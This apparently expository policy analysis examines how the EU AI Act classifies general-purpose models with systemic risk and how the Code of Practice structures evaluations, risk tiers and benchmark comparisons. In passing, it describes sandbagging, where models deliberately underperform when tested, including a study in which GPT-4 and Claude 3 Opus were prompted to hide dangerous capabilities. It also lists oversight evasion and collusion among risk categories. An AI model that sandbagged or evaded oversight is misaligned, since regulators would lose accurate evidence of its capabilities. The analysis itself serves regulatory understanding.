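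### The listed capabilities and the four mandatory risks

The Code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk:

- **Harmful skills:** offensive cyber operations, CBRN weapons, manipulation and serious infringement of fundamental rights.
- **Independent action:** operating autonomously, learning new tasks, long-term planning, reasoning about itself, evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research.
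- **Inputs and equipment:** processing several modalities, using tools and controlling physical systems.

The Code also lists ten propensities, meaning tendencies in how a model behaves. They include hallucination (making things up), discriminatory bias, lawlessness, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI models.

Several of these items, including autonomy, tool use and the ability to learn new tasks, also appear in Annex XIII. A signatory uses the list to work out which risks its model might pose. It doesn't have to test all 24 items, and the Code gives no scale for any of them.

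Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For CBRN and cyber offence, they must assess whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the harm attackers can do. This requires comparing what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could already achieve without it.

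A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. Here the Code repeats the Act's definition, with nothing on how to measure high-impact capabilities.

### The standard for evaluations

Signatories can evaluate a model with methods such as benchmarks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare what people achieve with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators can find abilities they weren't looking for.

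The full evaluation before release must meet three requirements, whatever method it uses. The results must be accurate within the test, which depends on having enough questions and keeping test data out of the training set. They must be a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. The quick automated checks that signatories run during development are exempt from these requirements.

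The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and give the model the tools that customers are likely to give it. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it detects that it is being tested.

Elicitation can greatly change a score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's standard with what companies report. One practice it records is "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 83% this way, so two companies could report 30% and 83% for equally capable models.

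Unlike the Code, the capability index proposed to the JRC would test every model in the same modest set-up. The Code's approach is better for finding dangers, but it makes scores from different companies harder to compare.

Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Evaluators should get adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't specify what the right level of access means in practice.

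The provider sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report describes how the provider elicited and scored the model's answers, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples might reveal a formatting fault like those that seem to have spoiled some scores in the JRC study, but they are far too few to check a score. The AI Office can ask for more.

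### Risk tiers set by the provider

For each of the four mandatory risks, a signatory defines tiers of increasing danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also reflect propensities or risk estimates. At least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The signatory then explains which safeguards each tier requires and adds a safety margin in case, for example, its tests understated the model's abilities. It can proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

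The Code doesn't set scores for these tiers. Suppose two signatories use the same 100 cyber tasks, and one sets its top tier at 40 solved tasks and the other at 70. If each has a model that solves 55, only the first needs its strictest safeguards. Both may be following the Code if they can justify their choices.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a model is in the systemic-risk class | The Act sets the conditions; the Commission decides on rebuttals and designations |
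| Which four risks every signatory assesses | The Code |
| Which tests to run | The provider, within the Code's quality standard |
| Where each risk tier begins and what risk is acceptable | The provider |
| Which reference model and benchmarks to use for the "similarly safe" rule | The provider, within the Code's criteria |

The AI Office sees the unredacted framework and can question a tier that looks too lenient. But the Code has no procedure for approving tiers in advance and sets no common figure that every provider must use.

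Many large developers already had safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For companies without a framework, METR (2025) published a template based mainly on the Code, with example wording and sections for the provider to fill in. Such templates may make frameworks look more alike, but they don't make one company's tiers equivalent to another's.

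### The "similarly safe" rule and its benchmark test

The Code comes closest to comparing models directly in its rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider can do less work on a model by showing that, for a given risk, the model is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. The provider must also know the reference model well, so it is usually one of the provider's own.

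The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. No other known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its Model Report.

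A new model that is exactly as capable as the reference model can fail the requirement that all its scores be no higher, because chance alone will put it ahead on about half the benchmarks. With no margin of error, it would pass two independent benchmarks about one time in four, and five about one time in 32. A provider therefore has a reason to choose few benchmarks, and the outcome depends heavily on what it considers a "negligible" margin. The Code also lets it disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

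The Code's cybersecurity rules also compare models. A signatory doesn't have to protect a model under the Code if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the Code doesn't specify how to establish inferiority, or whether a model that is worse overall but better at biology counts as inferior. The phrase "match or exceed" in Article 3(64) leaves much the same question open.

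### Bench-2-CoP: how well public benchmarks cover the list

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks test the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and selected five benchmarks these companies used. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

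Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the items each one tests. The researchers tried three language models on the same sample, chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its labels agreed best with the experts', and used it to label all the questions. A question could have several labels.

| Item | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
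| Processing several modalities | 9,502 |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 31 |
| CBRN weapons | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI models | 0 |
| Conflict with other AI models | 0 |

When all six benchmarks count equally, 61.6% of questions concern hallucination and 31.2% reliability. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the Code requires.

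That conclusion is sound, but many of the numbers are less reliable than they look. The largest category is inflated because a wrong answer to almost any factual question can count as a hallucination, a problem acknowledged in the study. The MMLU figure also seems to include about 100,000 practice questions distributed with the benchmark, since MMLU itself has only about 16,000.

The judge agreed well with the experts on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But these averages depend mostly on common labels. If only 17 questions in the collection concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the experts' labels can't show whether the judge labels such questions correctly. The judge found only 29 questions on offensive cyber operations in MMLU, although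 computer security is one of MMLU's subjects.

The judge almost certainly mislabelled many questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It labelled 1,852 of them, nearly three quarters of the exam, as tests of whether a model uses its capabilities in harmful ways, which is hardly plausible for an academic exam. The experts' sample included only 30 questions from that exam, so even a serious error there would have had little effect on the overall agreement.

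The error also affects the study's coverage estimates for the Code's four mandatory risks. These estimates are 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. More than half of the CBRN figure comes from the doubtful "harmful ways" label. The manipulation figure is high because it includes all the questions on hallucination and bias. The 642 questions labelled as testing manipulation are 0.3% of the total.

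The choice of benchmarks matters even more than the judge. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they considered them less relevant to safety. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. None of the six benchmarks tests a model on long tasks with real tools, so it isn't surprising that they contain almost nothing on autonomy. The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues mentioned more specialised evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they aren't part of a standard public process.

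The study also used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, whereas the final Code has 14 and ten. The study omits serious infringement of fundamental rights and merges two kinds of misalignment. These differences don't affect the main result that a provider can't demonstrate safety with a high MMLU score.

### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April. Eight names, none of them a leading model developer, had disappeared, and one was new. Many signatories have no systemic-risk model, so they need only the chapters on transparency and copyright.

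Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta still hadn't signed by the end of July 2026, according to Soares, although it joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content that month.

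No Chinese companies were on the first list of signatories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had still not signed in September 2026. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because at least five of the 11 developers within 15 points of the leader on Epoch AI's index are Chinese. If their models are in the systemic-risk class, these developers have the same legal duties as the signatories, but they haven't promised to report evaluations in the Code's format.

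OpenAI has signed the Code. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, it also published an account of how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### The AI Office's work on evaluations

The AI Office started building a network of evaluators before the Code was final. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended a first workshop in December 2024, and a second followed in April 2025. The Office later held a workshop on how qualified and independent the Code's external evaluators should be. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum.

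The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The questions include whether evaluators should see a provider's training data and the models it uses only internally, who should judge the evaluators' qualifications, and when a provider may delay or redact their findings.

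Embedded evaluators could check several things that the AI Office now has to take largely on trust, such as whether a provider tested its model with the best available tools. They might also see records of training compute. But the workshop is about assessing risks from models already classified as posing systemic risk, and it will collect opinions rather than set rules.

The AI Office will need more staff to do more of this work. According to Soares, the Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

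### Using the Code's results for classification

In their present form, the Code's evaluations can't supply the measure that Article 51 lacks. They are tied to particular risks, and each provider chooses its own tests, elicitation methods and tiers. Article 51 needs a way to compare a model with the most advanced models on the same tests, run the same way. For example, a provider's statement that its model has reached the second of its own cyber tiers doesn't establish how the model compares with a competitor's.

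The "similarly safe" rule compares two models on the same benchmarks, but the provider chooses a reference model that it considers safe. To use the rule for classification, the Commission would have to choose the reference from among the most advanced models on the market. Requiring lower scores on every benchmark would also leave unclear how to classify models that score higher than the reference on some benchmarks and lower on others.

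The Model Reports are still valuable to the AI Office because the Act compares a model with capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, and the Office now receives detailed records from most of the companies that develop those models. The Office could make these records comparable by agreeing with signatories on a short set of common tests, with fixed tools and token limits, for signatories to run alongside their own. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to promote consistent application of the Code, would be an obvious place to negotiate these tests.

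The common tests would need to cover general ability as well as the four risks, and the AI Office would have to run them on models from companies that haven't signed the Code. It can already test these companies' open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's. For their closed models, it would often have to rely on the access the provider sells to the public, and some providers forbid customers to publish or even run comparative tests.

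## The objection that the capability test has no defined measure

Article 51(1)(a) puts a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Critics object that lawmakers specified "indicators and benchmarks" for judging this but never defined a measure. A provider can therefore test its model on many benchmarks and still not know whether the model is in the class.

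A usable measure has five parts. The first is a construct, the quality the tests are supposed to capture, such as general problem-solving ability. The next three are a named set of tests, a rule for combining their scores and a cut-off. The last is a protocol for running the tests, with margins of error, so that two testers get similar results and know how far to trust them. The table compares the Act and the Commission's guidelines with the capability index by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the expert proposal aimed most directly at this test.

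| Part | AI Act | Commission guidelines | Proposed capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Capabilities of the most advanced models | The same, judged at the time of notification | General ability, as the factor common to several benchmarks |
| Named tests | None | None; the provider chooses | Six, of which the formula uses four |
| Way to combine them | None | None | A weighted sum |
| Cut-off | None for capability | None, and no fixed level | The score of a reference model that the regulator chooses |
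| Protocol and margins of error | None | None for benchmarks | A partial protocol, with no margin for close cases |

The EU has all five parts of a measure for training compute, its proxy for capability, but only fragments of one for capability itself. For compute, the guidelines define what to count, offer two ways to estimate it, sum it across the stages of training and accept an error of 30%. The Act sets the cut-off at 10^25 FLOP.

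### Legal certainty

Lawyers and companies mostly complain that providers can't predict what the Commission will decide. DLA Piper calls the rebuttal criteria discretionary and says the Commission keeps broad leeway to decide which capabilities match those of "the most advanced models". The firm considers this breadth deliberate, because the Commission expects the standard to evolve.

The firm's lawyers have also seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute. This keeps the institutions below the Commission's threshold for modified models, so only a measure of capability would reveal the change.

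Some academics worry more about political influence than about planning. Hacker and colleagues cite an earlier warning that undefined benchmarks could lead to inconsistent, politically influenced designations under the Act. One scholar they cite, Palumbo, asks how much political discretion the EU has delegated and to whom. He contrasts the Act with financial regulation, where authorities have had fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators for systemic risk. But financial regulators had an easier task because banks already report their debts and assets in a common unit.

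The Commission faces political pressure when it regulates American companies. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. Many of the leading model developers are also American. If the Commission designated one of their models, it could defend the decision more easily with a result from a published method than with an overall assessment of seven unweighted criteria.

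### What industry asked for

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an anonymous industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, responds to a question from the Commission's spring 2025 consultation. It calls capability evaluations the best metric, but says that relying fully on benchmarks would provide too little legal certainty because they saturate, quickly fall out of use and lack standard methods. It therefore supports a compute threshold for now, raised to 10^26 FLOP, with a capability test as an "optional alternative".

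If providers could choose between the current compute threshold and the proposed capability index, with GPT-4o as the index's reference model, both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would stay out of the systemic-risk class. Meta would choose the index for Llama, which only the compute threshold catches, and DeepSeek would choose the compute threshold for V3, which only the index catches. An optional route is reasonable for rebutting the presumption, and providers already have one, but it shouldn't replace the Commission's power to classify a model on capability.

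The paper also proposes six categories of general ability for comparing a modified model with its original:

- general reasoning and knowledge;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- spatial understanding;
- reasoning over long texts;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- software engineering on whole code repositories.

The four benchmarks in the JRC study's formula properly cover only the first two, since its programming test, HumanEval, involves writing short programs. Industry and the Commission's outside experts were therefore both trying to measure general capability but had different constructs in mind.

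The draft Code of Practice and the industry paper also differed on how to combine results. The draft Code allowed a modified model to count as safely derived only if it scored no higher than the original on all the benchmarks. The industry paper proposed requiring this in only a majority of categories. If two models are equally capable and chance decides which one scores higher in each of six independent categories, the modified model passes the strict rule about one time in 64 and the majority rule about one time in three. The majority rule would reject fewer harmless modifications, but it would also pass a model that had become much better at acting autonomously, as long as its other scores hadn't risen. The final Code kept the requirement for all scores.

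### Moving standards and judicial review

In response to the demand for a fixed score, the European Commission says that the required level of capability has to change over time, because the Act defines it by comparison with the most advanced models. This is correct, since a score set at the level of the most advanced models in 2025 would include many ordinary models two years later.

A standard can change over time and still be precise, however. Under the EU's statistical definition, people are at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. That threshold changes every year, but anyone with the data can calculate it. The capability test has no agreed measure comparable to income and no cutoff comparable to the 60%. The Commission's reply therefore answers the demand for a fixed number, but not for a method of calculating the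 threshold.

Judicial review is a better answer to the fear of arbitrary decisions. The Commission must give reasons when it decides on a rebuttal, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts. A legal briefing for Swiss companies on Mondaq lists similar safeguards for the AI Office's enforcement powers, including access to the file. To reject a rebuttal, the Commission would have to explain why it considered the model comparable to the leading ones, and that explanation should include the scores it relied on.

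A series of such decisions could produce a measure, as happened in EU competition law. The Treaty of Rome prohibited abuse of a dominant position in 1957 without giving a figure, and in 1991 the Court of Justice held that a market share of 50% is normally enough to show dominance. But that took more than 30 years, while recent AI models have led Epoch AI's index for about three months at most.

The courts also need a decision to review. A provider just under the compute threshold has no rejection to contest, so it can't ask the General Court whether its model matches the most advanced ones. Review protects a provider against a badly reasoned decision but doesn't help it work out its duties in advance.

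### Whether benchmarks can support a legal threshold

Even a precise formula would be of little use if the scores in it meant little. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. All seven researchers work at the JRC but write in their own name. They conclude that quantitative benchmarks are currently "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" provide the assurances that policymakers want.

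Eriksson and colleagues' most basic concern is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers claim. In one study they describe, a model seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images with drains. A language model can likewise score well on exam questions through cues or memory that won't help it elsewhere. Eriksson and colleagues report that this problem is worst for benchmarks that claim to measure general ability, and an index for high-impact capabilities would have to measure that.

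They found similar weaknesses in how testers run benchmarks. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in one study, only four came with scripts for repeating the results, and no more than ten involved several runs or reported statistical significance. Without repeated runs, a regulator can't tell whether a two-point gap between two models is real. This uncertainty is tolerable in a company's advertising, but not if two points decide whether a provider has eight main duties or four.

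Contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, can produce much larger errors. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The model regularly solved problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers to the earlier problems. Another study found that the developers of only nine out of 30 models had reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

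A legal threshold also gives developers a reason to make their models score below it. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their performance on harmless ones. They also found that developers can adjust a model to reach a specific score. If the cut-off were 60%, a developer could aim for 58%, which would look much less suspicious than a sudden drop.

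Eriksson and colleagues also warn against using citation counts to decide which benchmarks to trust. A benchmark may become standard simply because its makers released it alongside a popular model. Hobbhahn and colleagues still suggest more than 100 citations as a sign that a benchmark is widely accepted, so advice from inside the JRC conflicts with a study the JRC published.

The review is good evidence that these faults exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because Eriksson and colleagues started from well-known critical papers, followed their citations, and left out most papers that propose new benchmarks or remedies. They do say that promising remedies exist. Their conclusion also concerns assurance, such as proof that a model is safe. Classification is less demanding, because a model classified by mistake must undergo more testing, whereas a mistaken safety certificate could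 let a dangerous model onto the market. An imperfect benchmark can be good enough for classification if the regulator examines close cases further.

The review doesn't support the simple remedy of writing a list of benchmarks into law either. Eriksson and colleagues think standard benchmarks may not be necessary and that regulators mainly need standard ways to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy. This puts them at odds with critics who want legal certainty above all, which a named test with a fixed cut-off would give providers even if it measured the wrong thing.

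### Would a fixed test invite gaming?

In the Commission's defence, these findings also support the argument that a fixed public test would soon be outdated and easy to manipulate. Several benchmarks in the JRC's proposed index were already near saturation when the study came out, and OpenAI has since found that leading models had memorised parts of another.

Manipulating the leading model's score can also distort a relative test by keeping other models out of the class. Suppose the leading model's true score is 80%, memorised answers raise it to 88%, and any model within ten points counts as a match. An honestly tested model that scores 75% should be in the class, but it appears to be 13 points behind and stays out. Its developer would avoid the duties that come with the class, despite having done nothing wrong. The AI Office would therefore need uncontaminated results for the leading models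 as well as for the model it is classifying.

Private questions would help with this. The AI Office could publish the method, the kinds of task and some examples, but keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly. Providers would lose some certainty because they couldn't run the exact test, but they could practise on the examples and would know the rule for a match. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the Act already gives the scientific panel and the European Artificial Intelligence Board a part in developing benchmarks.

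Time is a harder constraint, because a provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, and some evaluations take weeks or months to set up and run, according to research cited in one review. A long test therefore can't be the first step, though it could confirm or correct a classification after training.

The risk of gaming is a good reason not to publish a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't explain why the Commission has no published rule on how to choose tests, combine scores or treat close results. The Commission could publish such a rule without revealing the questions.

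### No agreed method for calculating risk

Some scholars see a larger gap, because the Act classifies by risk but gives no method for calculating it. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating it in any document from the Act's 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. Their analysis concerns AI systems, such as those that are banned or high-risk, so it applies to general-purpose models only by analogy.

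Each part of the definition has several possible meanings. Probability, for example, depends on which event is being counted. If one chatbot conversation in a million causes serious harm, the risk from any single conversation is tiny, but at least one such harm is almost certain over ten million conversations a year. A company that estimates probability only from past cases can also report zero for a harm that hasn't happened yet, which gives it a reason to collect little data.

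Severity has no common unit, particularly for fundamental rights. The Commission concluded in 2021 that it couldn't express the Act's effects on these rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, for example from low to very high.

The simplest way to combine the two is expected risk:

expected risk = sum of (probability × severity) over all possible harms

Suppose a biological attack has a probability of 0.01% and a severity of 100,000 on some scale, and a minor harm has a probability of 50% and a severity of 20. Both have an expected risk of 10, although most people would worry far more about the attack. Gasiola and colleagues find a "severity-first" approach implied in the Act, in which the regulator first selects harms above a certain severity and then considers their probability. If the threshold were 1,000, the regulator would assess only the attack.

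Systemic risk adds a further difficulty because, on Hacker and colleagues' reading, a regulator has to establish that the most advanced models significantly increase a risk compared with older ones. This requires two estimates of the risk, one for each group of models. If an advanced model seems to raise the yearly probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.03%, but either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, the regulator can't be confident that there is any increase.

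Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where companies choose the interpretation that puts their product in a lower risk class. The danger is greater for high-risk systems, because a provider can sometimes decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk. For general-purpose models, the Commission decides whether to accept a provider's rebuttal, but the provider still chooses which benchmark results to include in it, so a weaker form of the problem remains.

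The missing method matters most for classification if Hacker and colleagues are right that high-impact capabilities alone aren't enough, because the Commission would then have to assess risk before classifying a model. Either way, the gap affects the exception for capable models that pose no systemic risk and the later decision about which risks a provider may accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which compares the main approaches to AI regulation, finds that no major framework, the EU's included, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

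### Too few models, or too many

Hacker and colleagues believe that a test based on the most advanced models misses important sources of systemic risk. Banks or public authorities might use several ordinary models trained on similar data, which might all fail in the same way at once. A police force might rely on a biased model when deciding where to send patrols. A benchmark that tests one model on its own would detect neither problem. Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, under which a large platform keeps its status even if newer platforms have better technology.

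Qureshi and colleagues make a similar complaint about biological models. They point out that recital 110 lists biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development, so lawmakers were evidently considering more than the dangers of text. Yet a specialised model such as ESM3 can fall outside the rules because it may not be general-purpose.

Industry, by contrast, argues in its 2025 paper that the 10^25 FLOP threshold brings in less capable models than lawmakers intended. Not everyone who supports strict enforcement supports a wider class of models. SaferAI, for example, calls for concentrating on a few companies.

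A better measure wouldn't settle this disagreement. Even if everyone agreed that a model was 12 points behind the leader, industry could still argue for a margin of five points, and Hacker and colleagues could object to any comparison with the leader. The complaint that older or specialised models aren't covered is mainly about the definition, which only lawmakers can change. A measure would at least show which models each proposed cut-off includes.

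### Compute as the measure for now

The Commission's general defence is that compute works well enough for now. In its guidelines, it calls a criterion that includes training compute "the most suitable approach at present" for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and adds in a footnote that it may take benchmarks into account for this in future. On systemic risk, it calls compute only "a relevant metric" and expects to specify further tools by delegated act.

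The reasons for using compute in the first test only partly apply to the second. The Commission wanted a criterion that many companies, including small ones, could check easily. Far fewer companies have models near the frontier, and they already spend heavily on testing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Running a common set of tests on a finished model would not be a heavy burden for such a company.

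Using compute to decide who must notify is justified because providers can estimate it before training. Later decisions are made when the finished model is available, so this reason does not justify the lack of a capability measure for them. The Commission's defence explains the delay but does not answer the objection as it applies to those later decisions.

The delay is also getting harder to excuse. Article 51(3) obliges the European Commission to keep the test up to date by delegated act. Industry asked for such an act before the duties began in August 2025, though mainly to raise the compute threshold. The experts and governments that Bertuzzi mentions have since urged an update too.

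The Commission could fill part of the gap without a delegated act. In 2025, industry complained that there was no standard method for measuring training compute either. The Commission responded in its final guidelines by describing two methods and setting a tolerance for error. The guidelines could also recommend tests, settings and a way to report uncertainty for the benchmark evidence in rebuttals. As the Commission reads the Act, it would need a delegated act only to make a benchmark score trigger the duty to notify.
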